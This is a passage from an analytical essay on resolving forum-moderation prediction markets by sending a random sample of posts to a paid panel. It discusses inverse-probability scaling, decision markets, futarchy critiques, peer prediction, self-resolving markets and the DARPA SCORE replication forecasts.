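Traders may also misinterpret the forum's published verdicts. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke reports experiments in which a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and used the average of a selected sample to estimate the average for the whole population. A trader who did the same with the forum's record would think the panel votes yes 45% of the time. The forum could help by publishing each judged post's chance of selection with its verdict.

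The plea-bargain comment on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post about juries describes a real case that scaling cannot fix. Scaling divides by the probability of a trial, which is zero for defendants who take a bargain. The commenter preferred to deny all plea bargains in a random sample of cases, which would give those defendants every reason to fight the charges.

Suppose a court has 10,000 cases. In 1% of them the defendant wants a trial for the publicity, and juries always convict. Juries would convict 60% of the other defendants, but almost all of them would rather take a plea bargain. After betting has closed, the court draws 100 cases at random and forbids bargains in them. About 99 of these cases involve ordinary defendants, so juries convict in about 60.4% of the sample. Outside the sample, another 99 publicity seekers choose a trial and are convicted. If bets pay out on every trial, a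 bet that pays $1 on conviction costs about 80 cents. If they pay out only on the 100 random cases, it costs about 60 cents. So the random trials fully correct the price only if the organisers void the bets on all other cases.

### Letting the price choose

Selecting posts by price is worse than selecting them by private complaints, because traders can change the price. The forum might send the panel only the posts that close above 50 cents, because it thinks wrongful removals do the most harm. Suppose a trader has spent $40 on no shares and then sees evidence that makes a yes verdict almost certain. The price of a yes share has risen to 70 cents, and if the post closes there, she will almost certainly lose her $40. With L at $100, she can spend another $35.67 on no shares and push the price down to 49 cents. The panel then never sees the post, and the forum returns all $75.67, so she avoids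 the loss by setting a price she knows is wrong.

Under a random draw, the purchase would not protect her first $40, and at a resolution rate of 5% it would add $1.78 to her expected losses. Under the price rule, traders who hold yes shares have the opposite incentive and will try to push the price back above 50 cents, so the outcome may depend on who trades last.

The forum would have a similar problem if it judged only the posts closest to 50 cents, since a trader could escape a losing bet by pushing the price away from 50. If it instead drew posts according to the amount of money on them, as Buterin suggested, someone with a winning bet could trade back and forth to make a review more likely. Inverse-probability scaling can remove these incentives, but only if every post keeps some chance of selection.

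### The theorem on decision markets

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, proved a closely related result about *decision markets*, which help someone choose between options by forecasting what will happen under each. The organiser then picks one option and voids the markets on the others, because nobody will see what would have happened under them.

In their example, a project manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market currently puts developer A's chance at 60% and developer B's at 80%. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she only corrects A's forecast, the manager still hires B, voids the market on A and pays her nothing. So she also lies about B, pushing B's forecast below 70%. The manager then hires A, and the expert collects her reward for improving A's forecast. She loses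 nothing by lying because the manager voids the market on B, and *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that what an expert does in a void market has no financial effect on her.

Chen and colleagues solve this by having the manager choose at random, giving every option some chance, and divide each score by the probability of picking that option. Suppose she hires the favourite 95% of the time and the other developer 5% of the time. With the quadratic score, correcting A's forecast from 60% to 70% earns 0.01 on average if someone checks it. If A is not the favourite, the expert has a 5% chance of earning 20 times the score, so the correction still earns 0.01 on average. If the expert lies about B to make A the favourite, the correction again earns 0.01, because the larger chance of payment comes with a smaller multiplier. But moving B's forecast from 80% to 69% lowers her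 expected score by 0.0121, so she loses 0.0021 on average by lying, whereas she would earn 0.01 by being honest.

The proof that this always works takes one line. The expert expects the sum, over all options, of

(chance of the option) × (score for that option) ÷ (chance of the option)

The chances cancel, so her expected total score is the same as if every forecast were certain to count. She no longer gains anything by influencing the decision.

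Chen and colleagues also proved that every option needs a positive chance of being chosen. Suppose the manager will never hire B, and two experts agree about A but disagree about B. Any given report would earn both experts the same amount on average, because B's performance never affects their pay. So no scoring rule can make honesty the single best report for both of them. The result extends earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, who showed that no scoring rule guarantees honest trading if the manager always picks the option that looks best.

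However, the manager's worst-case payment grows without limit as an option's chance of being chosen approaches zero. The smallest chance she can afford to give an option is the most that its market could require her to pay, before scaling, divided by her budget. If that payment is $69.31 and her budget is $1,000, each developer must have at least a 6.9% chance of being hired. She can give the remaining probability to her favourite.

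It is also hard to get the manager to follow the lottery. If the draw favours the slower developer, she has to hire him, which Chen and colleagues admit is "simply not credible behavior". A later journal version, by Chen, Ruberry and colleagues, also considers just asking a single expert to recommend an action.

The forum has an easier task because it can randomise its inquiries without randomising its decisions. It can remove every post that closes above 50 cents and still send any post, removed or not, to the panel afterwards. Mistakes from randomising are also less serious for the forum, since an unnecessary deliberation costs $500, while a bad hire could set a project back by months. Under the theorem, every post must have some chance of going to the panel. If that chance depends on the price or on information that traders lack, the forum must also divide the payoffs on each post by its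 chance of being sent.

After the draw, the forum's moderators may still be tempted to skip a post that closed at 99 cents, since spending $500 to review it might seem pointless. If they skip it, they are selecting by price again, and traders can push the prices of other posts to 99 cents to escape review.

### The dispute over conditional markets

Decision markets are central to *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal for a government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. Its critics argue that a decision market's prices can mislead even if nobody tries to manipulate them. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a society that makes the wrong decision by following such a market. The price of a conditional bet reflects what is likely if an option goes ahead, which may differ from what the option would cause. Dynomight jokes in *Prediction market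 does not imply causation* that investors would pay more for a bet that someone is charming and good-looking if it applied only to readers of Dynomight's blog, even though reading the blog doesn't make people charming.

Dynomight's 2025 essay "Futarchy's fundamental flaw" returns to the argument with a thought experiment about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People bet on whether each coin will land heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and voids the bets on the other.

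Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, turned this into a real market in which everyone would learn whether coin B was the heads coin or the tails coin 24 hours before the close. The price of coin B soon rose to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Buying made sense because if coin B was the heads coin, the organiser would flip it and the traders would win. If it was the tails coin, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip coin A instead and the traders would get their money back.

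The same article treats the example as a warning to design markets carefully. It compares the problem to gerrymandering, which is serious but not a reason to abandon elections. It notes that the coin market required exact odds, a scheduled announcement and a decision that followed automatically from the price. It also describes a later contest in which Manifold users chose their rock-paper-scissors moves by decision market and beat a single opponent 4–3. The article's author doubts that this was a meaningful test, and seven games are too few to show much.

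In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the price of coin B was badly biased before the announcement. He argues that this happens only when traders set a price before new information arrives and someone then makes a decision that depends on that information. In Bailey's market, the prices were accurate by the time it closed, because traders already knew coin B's secret.

Dynomight had also described a version in which the bias can last until the end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser ends the market and an equal chance that he reveals the nature of coin B. A trader who buys coin B therefore has an even chance that it is flipped before anyone knows its nature. If the reveal comes first, she either wins or gets a refund. The break-even price is about 74 cents, so the organiser may well flip coin B even though coin A is more likely to land heads. Hanson agrees that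 this price would be biased too. He would avoid the problem by opening a separate market just before each possible decision time, with the options of flipping coin A, flipping coin B or waiting.

Some readers of the essay replied that a trader should not overpay for coin B if her own purchase would make it the favourite, because the high price would no longer be a sign that someone else knew something. This is a good reason to doubt that traders will always make the worse option the favourite. But it does not fix the market with the random announcement, where she can reasonably pay 70 cents for coin B even if her purchase makes it the favourite.

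Hanson gives a more realistic example in *Decision Selection Bias*, in which a company's board knows more than traders do about whether to dismiss its chief executive. In a simplified version, two situations are equally likely. In the first, the company's shares will be worth $120 if he stays and $100 if he goes. In the second, they will be worth $60 if he stays and $90 if he goes. The board knows which situation it is in, so it keeps him in the first and dismisses him in the second. Traders therefore price the shares at $120 if he stays and $90 if he goes. On the traders' information alone he should go, since the shares would be worth an average of $95 without him and $90 with him, yet the prices seem to strongly favor keeping him. Hanson chose his own example to be a worst case and believes that such reversals are rare.

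He suggests letting insiders trade and announcing clearly when the decision will happen. Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. The board could roll two dice and, if both came up one, flip a coin to decide the chief executive's future. Traders would then look at prices that applied only if the coin was flipped.

The prices depend heavily on which bets pay out. Suppose the board flips a coin to decide 5% of the time and uses its own judgement otherwise. Bets that count only after a coin flip give the right prices, $90 if he stays and $95 if he goes. Bets that count after every decision give $118.50 and $90.25, which are almost as misleading as before. Hanson has also proposed that a futarchy randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept, because skipping a good change at random should do less harm than making a bad one at random. A reader asked whether the bets would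 also have to count only when the decision was random, and the board example suggests that they would.

The forum follows the stricter version of this remedy, since its bets pay out only on posts it draws at random. Nothing learned after the close affects whether the panel meets, so the order of events that Hanson warns about never occurs. It would occur if the forum judged a post only when damning evidence about it emerged later. A trader could then buy yes shares at a high price, as the Manifold users did with coin B, and expect a refund whenever the post turned out to be harmless.

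Randomising also requires control over whether the event happens. In an exchange in *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw*, one participant wants to know whether Apple would win a lawsuit against them but has no way to make Apple sue at random. The forum has the necessary control because it can send any post to its own panel. A court that wanted random trials would have to stop prosecutors and defendants from settling.

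## Theory: how few verdicts are enough, and what they cost

An incentive to report her opinion honestly may not give a forecaster any reason to form a good one. Reading a thread, checking its claims and learning how the panel thinks all take time, and she is compensated for that time only on posts that the panel judges.

### What a trader will spend on research

With L at $100, a trader who moves a price from 0.50 to 0.70 expects to gain $8.23 if the panel is certain to judge the post. Suppose she has no opinion yet, but six minutes of reading would leave her either 70% sure of a yes verdict or 70% sure of a no. Either result is worth $8.23 to her. At the panel's wage of $50 an hour, the reading costs $5, so she does it. In general, research that costs c is worthwhile only if

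q × G > c

where G is the gain it would bring if a verdict were certain. At a resolution rate of 2%, her expected gain of 16 cents pays for twelve seconds of reading. She would need a resolution rate of at least 61% to cover the full six minutes. A low rate drives out the people who would have to work for their opinions and leaves those who already know the answer or enjoy the reading.

Research that applies to many posts keeps more of its value as verdicts become rarer. Suppose a trader studies old verdicts and finds a type of complaint that the panel usually rejects, which lets her move the price on 100 of the 1,000 posts from 0.50 to 0.30. The panel will judge about two of those posts, so she expects to gain $16.46. If the forum grew to 100,000 posts but still held 20 deliberations, and a tenth of the posts were still of that type, her discovery would still be worth $16.46. Reading a single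 thread would be worth about a sixth of a cent. As verdicts become rarer, prices should therefore depend more on a post's type and less on what its thread contains. This is a weakness, because a careful panel is most likely to differ from a rule of thumb on unusual posts.

### The bill for a full subsidy

The forum can make up for rare verdicts by raising the stakes. With L at $100, the market maker can lose at most $69.31 on a judged post. If 2% of posts are judged, its expected loss is at most $1.39 per post, which is also the most that traders as a group can expect to earn for everything they find out about a post.

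To restore the original reward, the forum has to divide L by q, which gives $5,000. The maximum loss on each judged post is then $3,466, or about $69,300 over 20 posts. The 20 deliberations cost another $10,000. The total is $79,300, most of which now goes to traders. This is still much less than the $500,000 it would cost to deliberate on all 1,000 posts.

| Resolution rate | Cost of deliberation | L required | Maximum loss per judged post | Maximum total subsidy | Maximum total cost |
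|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $693 | $69,300 | $119,300 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $5,000 | $3,466 | $69,300 | $79,300 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $100,000 | $69,300 | $69,300 | $69,800 |

The total subsidy is the same in every row, because the forum pays on fewer posts but proportionally more on each. Having fewer verdicts therefore saves money on judges but not on the research that makes prices informative. Going from 20 verdicts to one would cut the total cost by only 12%.

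The forum would probably pay less than the maximum. If prices end at 0.70 or 0.30 and are right 70% of the time, its market maker loses an average of $411 per judged post, or about $8,200 in all. But the forum still needs $69,300 in reserve, or traders may doubt that it can pay them.

Larger subsidies also make it more tempting to publish obvious spam and bet on its removal. The most a spammer could expect to make from each post rises from $1.39 to $69.31 when L is $5,000. A better opening price would stop most of this. If software recognised the spam and opened its market at 0.99, the spammer would make about $1 per post.

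Good opening prices also let the same subsidy cover more ordinary posts. Suppose the software opens at 0.90 on posts that the panel removes 90% of the time. Even if traders know every verdict in advance, the market maker loses an average of 0.33 L per judged post, compared with 0.69 L if it opens at 0.50. Its worst loss on a single post rises to 2.30 L, which occurs when traders know in advance that the panel will keep a post that opened at 0.90.

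### Refunds, lotteries and cautious traders

When readers questioned his 2016 moderation proposal, Christiano replied that he saw no lower bound on how much ground truth, in the form of moderator verdicts, it would need. A moderator who charged an enormous fee would make each comment more expensive to handle, but might have to work only very rarely. He said verdicts are still needed for two purposes: to show bettors how the moderator thinks, and to move money from bad predictors to good ones. He thought the second mattered little for a small forum, because good and bad predictors win and lose most of their money elsewhere.

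The arithmetic above supports him if traders have unlimited money and care only about average winnings. A standard model of a more cautious trader is someone who maximises the average logarithm of her wealth, which leads to the fastest growth over a long series of bets. Suppose she believes that the chance of a yes verdict is m, and she puts a fraction f of her wealth into yes shares at price p. If the panel judges the post, the expected change in the logarithm of her wealth is

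g(f) = m ln(1 + f(1 − p)/p) + (1 − m) ln(1 − f)

If the market is void, her wealth stays the same, so her overall expected growth is q × g(f). The factor q does not affect which f is best, so she stakes (m − p)/(1 − p) of her wealth whatever the resolution rate. With a belief of 0.70 and a price of 0.50, that is 40%. However, her wealth grows only q times as fast as it would if every market were resolved. At her average rate of growth, she would double her money after about eight bets if every market were resolved, and after about 421 bets if q were 2%.

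The audit lottery multiplies the few payoffs by 1/q instead of refunding the other stakes. A risk-neutral trader should much prefer it, because each dollar staked earns an average of 40 cents, compared with 0.8 cents under refunds. But the cautious trader would lose 98.6% of her bets, so she stakes only 0.4% of her wealth. If she has $10,000, she stakes about $40 in the lottery and expects to gain $16, whereas under refunds she stakes $4,000 and expects to gain $32. Her long-run growth is also less than half as fast in the lottery as under refunds.

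If she could buy the insurance Hanson suggested at fair odds, her wealth would grow exactly as fast as it does with refunds. With refunds, cautious people get the same protection without having to buy it.

### What stops the rate from falling to zero

Refunds do not solve the problem of limited wealth, because the forum has to increase L as verdicts become rarer, and a larger L makes the price more expensive to move. Suppose the same cautious trader, with $10,000 and a belief of 0.70, trades on a single post that opens at 0.50. When L is $100, she moves the price almost all the way to 0.70. When L is $5,000, as it must be at a resolution rate of 2%, she stops at about 0.64. At a rate of 0.1%, L is $100,000 and she stops at about 0.52. Other traders who agree with her can push the price further, but the forum needs more of them, or richer ones, as it lowers the rate.

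Even a trader who doesn't mind risk has to tie up her money. With L at $5,000, moving one price from 0.50 to 0.70 takes $2,554. Doing this on all 1,000 posts would take $2.55 million, for an expected gain of about $8,200, or 0.32%. If she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the bets would be worthwhile only if she got her money back within about 23 days. At a resolution rate of 0.1%, she would need it back in little more than a day.

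Letting stakes earn a return would reduce this cost. In Hanson's 1990 design, the bank that holds the stakes can pay interest on them, and traders can bet with shares or bonds. The forum could also ask for less collateral. It will draw exactly 20 posts, so someone who stakes $2,554 on each of 1,000 posts can lose at most about $51,000, and a deposit of that size would cover all her bets. This works only if the number of draws is fixed in advance.

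Trust matters more when verdicts are rare and expensive. A trader who suspects that the forum will cancel half of its draws should treat a 2% rate as 1%, and do less research. She has reason to suspect this if a single draw could cost the forum $69,300, because the forum could avoid the bill by finding an excuse to cancel. Cheating is also harder to detect when draws are rare. If the forum draws each post independently at a 2% rate, the chance that an honest forum draws none of 1,000 posts is about two in a billion. At 0.1% the chance is 37%, so an absence of draws would not show that the forum had cheated. A public lottery would help, as would depositing the subsidy and the panel's fee with a third party before trading opens.

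The forum also needs enough verdicts to find out whose forecasts deserve attention. Under the quadratic score, a careful forecaster who always reports 0.70 or 0.30 and is right 70% of the time averages 0.79, while a lazy one who reports 0.50 on everything averages 0.75. After 20 verdicts, the careful forecaster has the higher score 77% of the time, they tie 11% of the time, and the lazy one is ahead 11% of the time. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error after about 84 verdicts. The forum can add up its verdicts over several weeks, but a forum that judges one post a week would need more than a year and a half to reach that number.

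### Small disputes and paid forecasters

Abramowicz's book *Predictocracy* suggests using markets for matters as small as individual cases in small claims courts. Peter McCluskey, a professional stock trader, objects in *Book review* that the obvious ways of doing this would need subsidies far larger than the courts' current costs. He can imagine such markets becoming affordable only if software made most of the decisions. Even then, he doubts that a market for every case would be better than a few careful evaluations of whether to trust the software. Abramowicz also claims that a few dollars of subsidy per person would be enough for markets on how nice people are. McCluskey thinks this is too low by several orders of magnitude if the traders are human.

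Markets save money when the trusted process costs much more than a good guess about its result, so the force of the objection depends on that difference. In the forum example, a trader who spent as long on a post as a panellist would use $100 worth of time, while the full panel would cost $500, so the market would be cheaper if no more than a few traders did this. But if a single official could settle the dispute in an hour for $50, a subsidy large enough to interest even one careful trader would cost more than the ruling. Small claims are therefore a poor fit for human traders, and McCluskey's exception for software matters more now than it did in 2008.

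Paying forecasters directly may be more practical than running thousands of markets. Each market needs its own subsidy and takes more effort to use than a form for entering a probability. At six minutes a post and $50 an hour, a forecaster could estimate all 1,000 posts for $5,000. She would earn the same wage however few posts were drawn for a verdict. She would also earn it if she only skimmed the threads, so the forum would need to add a bonus for accuracy on judged posts and rehire people with good records. The main constraint would then be the 84 verdicts needed to tell a careful forecaster from a lazy one.

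### Paying people to agree with each other

If verdicts are so troublesome, the forum might try to do without them. In the simplest peer prediction scheme, the forum asks two users about each post and pays both if their answers match. The users can then match every time by always answering "yes". Later schemes discourage this by measuring agreement across many posts and subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each user says yes, so two users who always say yes earn nothing.

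Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that this is not enough when people can coordinate on something easier than careful reading. In their main example, students grade each other's essays and can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance. Users on the forum could likewise say yes whenever a post contains a swear word. Their answers would vary from post to post and agree with each other far more often than by chance, so they would look like real information.

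The paper's first two theorems cover any scheme that rewards people based only on one another's reports and works without prior knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. For every such scheme, there are situations in which honest, careful reporting is not the best outcome for everyone taking part. If careful reading takes effort and the easy cue takes none, there are situations in which everyone is better off using the cue. The proof relies on the fact that the scheme cannot distinguish which signal people are reporting. If the cue and the careful judgement have the same statistical pattern across users, both earn the same payments, and users who rely on the cue also save themselves the work. Earlier experiments with peer prediction gave mixed results, and in at least one, participants did settle on uninformative answers.

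### Adding a few checks

Gao and colleagues then let the organiser compare some reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. They asked whether the organiser needs fewer of these checks when it uses peer prediction for the remaining reports or when it pays a fixed amount for them.

With fixed payments, a user works carefully if the chance of a check, multiplied by the extra reward that care earns on a checked post, is greater than the cost of the effort. The same condition applies to the trader at the start of this section. Suppose careful reading costs $5 and agrees with the panel 80% of the time, the swear-word cue agrees 55% of the time, and the forum pays $1,000 for agreement on a checked post. Care then earns an extra $250 per checked post on average, so a user breaks even at a checking rate of 2%. Above that rate, careful reading is a user's best choice whatever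 the other users do.

Suppose the forum also pays users $10 for agreeing with each other on unchecked posts. If everyone uses the cue, they always agree and earn $10. If everyone reads carefully and makes independent mistakes, they agree 68% of the time and earn an average of $6.80. The checks must make up for the lost $3.20 as well as the $5 of effort. Everyone does better by reading carefully only when more than about 3.2% of posts are checked, which takes 33 verdicts instead of 20 and adds $6,500 to the cost of the panel.

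Their third theorem generalises this. Suppose that, if effort were free and nothing were checked, all users could settle on the cue and would earn more by doing so than by being careful. Then adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed to make careful, honest reporting the best outcome for everyone. Under some further assumptions, Gao and colleagues showed that peer prediction schemes from a dozen earlier papers meet this condition. They also point to a peer-grading system that gave fixed payments for unchecked work. Two of them had helped to run it for three years in a large class, and they judged it effective.

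The theorem covers the number of checks but leaves out how much money the organiser pays, which is reasonable when the rewards are grades or badges. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion for paid work. Very few checks are enough if the organiser can punish bad reports harshly, but in most real jobs it cannot fine people for their mistakes.

In the forum example, with a $1,000 bonus for agreeing with the panel, a 2% chance of a check and 80% accuracy, the forum pays an average of $16 for each report that takes $5 worth of work. If it could instead fine users $1,000 for disagreeing, it could pay a flat $9 per report and collect an average of $4 back in fines, for a net cost of $5. Users would have the same incentive to read carefully rather than use the cue.

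Xu and colleagues measure a payment scheme by the share of work an organiser would have to check to motivate people equally well at the same total cost. In one simulation, 50 workers each label 50 of 500 items, so that each item gets five labels, and higher-ranked workers earn more. For a moderate level of effort, simply scoring workers on agreement did better than checking 60% of the items. Agreement scores do well because they use all of a worker's answers. If the organiser checks 2% of items, there is a 36% chance that none of a worker's 50 items are among them, so her score is a poor measure of how hard she worked.

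These results are consistent with the theorem because the simulated workers never coordinate on a cue that takes little effort to check. They report what they saw, and the model covers only how much effort they put into looking. Agreement scores could help the forum notice one user who stops reading while the others continue. They offer little protection if most users find the same shortcut, which seems the greater danger on a public forum where people can talk to each other.

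### Markets that settle themselves

A market can also pay traders without a verdict. *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) proposes a play-money market that ends with a random draw. If the final price is 0.80, yes shares have an 80% chance of paying out. A trader who bought yes shares at 0.50 therefore has a reason to share her evidence and persuade others to raise the price. The model assumes that no single trader can distort the final price and that traders do not think ahead about who might join later. Even under these assumptions, a trader can profit as much from a persuasive false claim as from a true one, unless someone else exposes it.

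Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have a more careful design. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report their own. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the verdict. A trader who changed the forecast from a to b receives

L × [r ln(b/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))]

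except that the last k traders receive a flat fee. With L at $100, someone who raised the forecast from 0.50 to 0.70 gains $16.70 if the last forecast is 0.80 and loses $8.72 if it is 0.50.

The flat fee removes a trader's incentive to exaggerate. If the last trader came immediately after her, she could exaggerate to make that trader more confident, because confident agreement pays more than uncertain agreement. If her report were hidden from the last trader, she would instead shift her forecast towards what an uninformed person would believe. When enough people with independent information come in between, their evidence far outweighs her influence on the last forecast, and her best guess of that forecast is her own honest belief.

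Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient k. If each trader has one independent yes-or-no clue, six later clues are enough, whether the clues are all right 55%, 70% or 90% of the time. But if some traders have 55% clues and others have 90% clues, the formula gives about 1,500 for the traders with 55% clues. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so a smaller number might work in practice, but few forum posts will attract even six informed traders.

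With k large enough, honest reporting is an equilibrium. The proof assumes that traders are rational and risk-neutral, that their clues are independent given the true answer, and that each clue is informative but not decisive. The most demanding assumption is that all traders start from the same probabilities and know that they do, a condition Brown and McCormick considered necessary. Without it, a trader in the minority would do better to predict where the majority will end up.

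The design also has equilibria in which people reveal nothing. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody improves on it, so nobody earns more than the flat fees. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this implausible because honest trading pays more. That argument is weaker when information is costly. Ten minutes of reading might earn a trader $8.23 but costs $8.33 at the panel's wage, so doing no work for no payment may be better. Traders might also converge on the swear-word cue. The theorems in Gao and colleagues do not strictly apply here, because the organiser must know something about the traders' clues to choose k, but the payments do not tie the last forecast to careful judgement. Srinivasan and colleagues leave costly effort and risk aversion to future work, and call experimental tests the most important next step.

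We can learn little about how few verdicts are enough from ordinary markets that happened to settle on their own prices. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, which correctly predicted 75% of the results. But the traders had bet expecting to be paid on the real results. The survey gives no other reason to expect a market with no underlying value to work, and classifies the design by Srinivasan and colleagues as a form of peer prediction instead.

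Such a scheme can still rely on trusted judges. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser with k trusted people could have them make the last k forecasts, so that earlier traders would be predicting people who have no reason to mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a similar grading arrangement by de Alfaro and colleagues, in which teachers check a top layer of students and each lower layer earns rewards for agreeing with the one above. Students in every layer then have reason to grade honestly, provided the checks on the first layer are strict enough and students know which layer they are in.

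The forum must choose what to do with the 980 posts that the panel never sees. Settling them on their last forecasts would give a trader her full expected gain of $8.23 with L at only $100, so she would need to stake $51.08 on a post instead of $2,554. The forum's maximum subsidy would still be about $69,300, plus the flat fees. But the forum would rely on traders to share the same starting beliefs and to expect strangers to be honest. Refunding bets on the 980 posts requires neither, but the forum would then need traders with enough money and patience to bet on posts that will almost never get a verdict.

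## Forecasting tournaments in which only a sample was checked

In the largest contest resembling the forum's scheme, the organisers asked people to bet on 3,000 published research claims but expected other scientists to test only about 100 of them. Each test was a *replication*, in which researchers repeat a study with new data to see whether they get the same result. Like a panel's hearing, a replication costs far more than a forecast of its outcome. However, its outcome is a laboratory result rather than the product of deliberation, so a trader has to judge whether the original finding is real and whether the new study is big enough to detect it, not which arguments would persuade a panel.

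### Betting on 3,000 research claims

In 2019 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced the programme Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE). The department uses social science to design plans and guide investments, and it wanted to estimate how far it could trust each of 3,000 papers. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes the part of the programme that relied on betting. The Center for Open Science extracted the main claims from the papers. In each monthly round, forecasters spent a week answering surveys on up to 300 claims and then traded on them for two weeks.

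A separate group chose which claims to test. Liu and colleagues call the selection a stratified random sample, meaning that the group drew claims at random within sets of similar papers. Gordon's doctoral thesis, *Estimating credibility of science claims* (2021), reprints the plan of the team running the markets and says that the team would not learn which claims had been drawn. In the plan, the team expected about 100 direct replications (a resolution rate of 3.3%) and another 100 checks repeating the original analysis on existing data.

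An automated market maker set the prices. It opened each market at a price based on the original study's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one reported. Claims with a p-value of 0.001 or less opened at 0.80, those between 0.001 and 0.01 at 0.40, and the rest at 0.30.

Traders received 300 points a round and could earn up to 30% more by staying active. A winning share paid one point, while all shares in an untested claim paid nothing. This rule would have driven away almost everyone if they had been betting their own money, but the points were free and expired at the end of the round if unspent. The small chance of a test reduced the expected return on every share by the same proportion, so a trader still did best by buying the shares priced lowest relative to her own estimates.

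The team planned to divide about $9,000 a round among the traders in proportion to the points they earned. This had much the same effect as inverse-probability scaling. Ten of the 300 claims were expected to resolve, so the prize money came to about $900 for each tested claim, compared with about $30 for each claim forecast.

A trader had 300 points, and raising one price from 0.40 to 0.60 took about 58, so she could do it for only five claims. If she did, there was roughly a five in six chance that nobody would test any of them and she would win nothing. Spreading small bets over 40 claims could cut that risk to about one in four. A cautious trader therefore had a reason to make many small corrections instead of a few large ones.

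The first round drew 218 active traders, who made 1,729 trades, or fewer than six per claim. Its prize money came to about $41 per active trader, which is not much for studying 300 claims. By the time Liu and colleagues wrote their paper, more than 1,500 people had signed up, but only about 150 were active.

### Paying forecasters before the results arrive

The replications would take at least a year, and the team worried that people would lose interest, so it set aside about a third of the prize money for the surveys and paid it out every month. Each batch of ten claims had $160 in prizes for the four best forecasters. Because nobody had tested the claims yet, the team ranked forecasters by *surrogate scoring*, which grades a forecast against a guess at the answer and corrects for how often such guesses are wrong.

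Suppose the guess is wrong with probability e, whatever the true answer. If S(yes) and S(no) are the scores that a forecast would earn under each answer, the surrogate score when the guess is "yes" is

[(1 − e) × S(yes) − e × S(no)] ÷ (1 − 2e)

and the two scores swap places when the guess is "no". Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports 0.70 earns 0.91 if a finding replicates and 0.51 if it doesn't. With e at 20%, her surrogate score is 1.04 when the guess is yes and 0.38 when it is no. If the finding would in fact replicate, the guess is yes 80% of the time and she averages 0.91, exactly what the true result would have earned her.

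The correction requires the right value of e, and the team had to estimate both the guesses and their error rates from the participants' own forecasts. Surrogate scoring is therefore a kind of peer prediction and has the weakness Gao and colleagues identified. If most forecasters looked only at the p-value, the guesses would follow the p-value too, and someone who read the paper and found a flaw might lose money. Paying only the top four also gives forecasters a reason to gamble, since an extreme forecast that happens to match the guess is more likely to win than a cautious one.

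Liu and colleagues report that participation rose after they began paying monthly prizes. They also found that survey answers weighted by surrogate score correlated strongly with market prices. This correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, because the surveys and the markets drew on the same pool of people, who could share the same mistakes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The COVID-19 pandemic had delayed the replications, so Gordon completed his thesis without any results. The results appeared in 2026 in a preprint by Mody and colleagues, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*. They checked the forecasts against 37 replications, about one for every 81 papers.

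The forecasts from Replication Markets were right in a median of 73% of these cases, with results ranging from 68% to 76%. Mody and colleagues also report a median AUC of 0.76, which means that given one finding that replicated and one that did not, the forecasts would rank the one that replicated higher 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 73% figure is very imprecise because it represents only 27 correct answers out of 37. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 85%. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's replications of 274 claims succeeded 55% of the time. If the 37 cases were typical, someone who always predicted success would have been right about 55% of the time, which is close to the lower end of the interval.

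The 37 claims that were tested may not be typical. The plan called for about 100 direct replications of claims drawn at random. If researchers were more likely to finish the studies that were cheap or easy to repeat, the final sample was no longer random. Traders might also have guessed which claims those were. Because of this possibility, the team asked forecasters whether each claim was more likely than average to be selected, and planned to check whether traders held more shares in the claims that were later tested.

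A second team, repliCATS, forecast the same 3,000 papers without a market. Its participants discussed each paper in a structured group, and the organisers combined their estimates mathematically. Its AUC was also 0.76, and it was right in 68% of the 37 cases, two fewer than Replication Markets. Betting was therefore not needed for this level of accuracy, and discussion may have done about as well. For the forum, it would be more important to compare either method with a quick reading by one person.

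SCORE also funded software to replace the forecasters. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, describe several systems designed to predict how human experts would rate a paper, including markets in which programs traded with each other. The systems matched the spread of human ratings modestly well but could not distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not. Software that learns to imitate traders can therefore reproduce the general pattern of their opinions without the accuracy that makes them useful. But these systems relied on methods such as knowledge graphs and semantic parsing, so their failure is weak evidence about how current language models would perform.

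### Did trading improve on the opening price?

The accuracy of a final price doesn't show what the traders contributed, because the opening price already contained information. A later SCORE project tested this on 100 claims from COVID-19 preprints. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that the opening prices, which were based only on the p-value, were 76% accurate, while the final prices were 69% accurate. The average survey answer was right 72% of the time, and the average answer of the five forecasters with the best surrogate scores 76% of the time.

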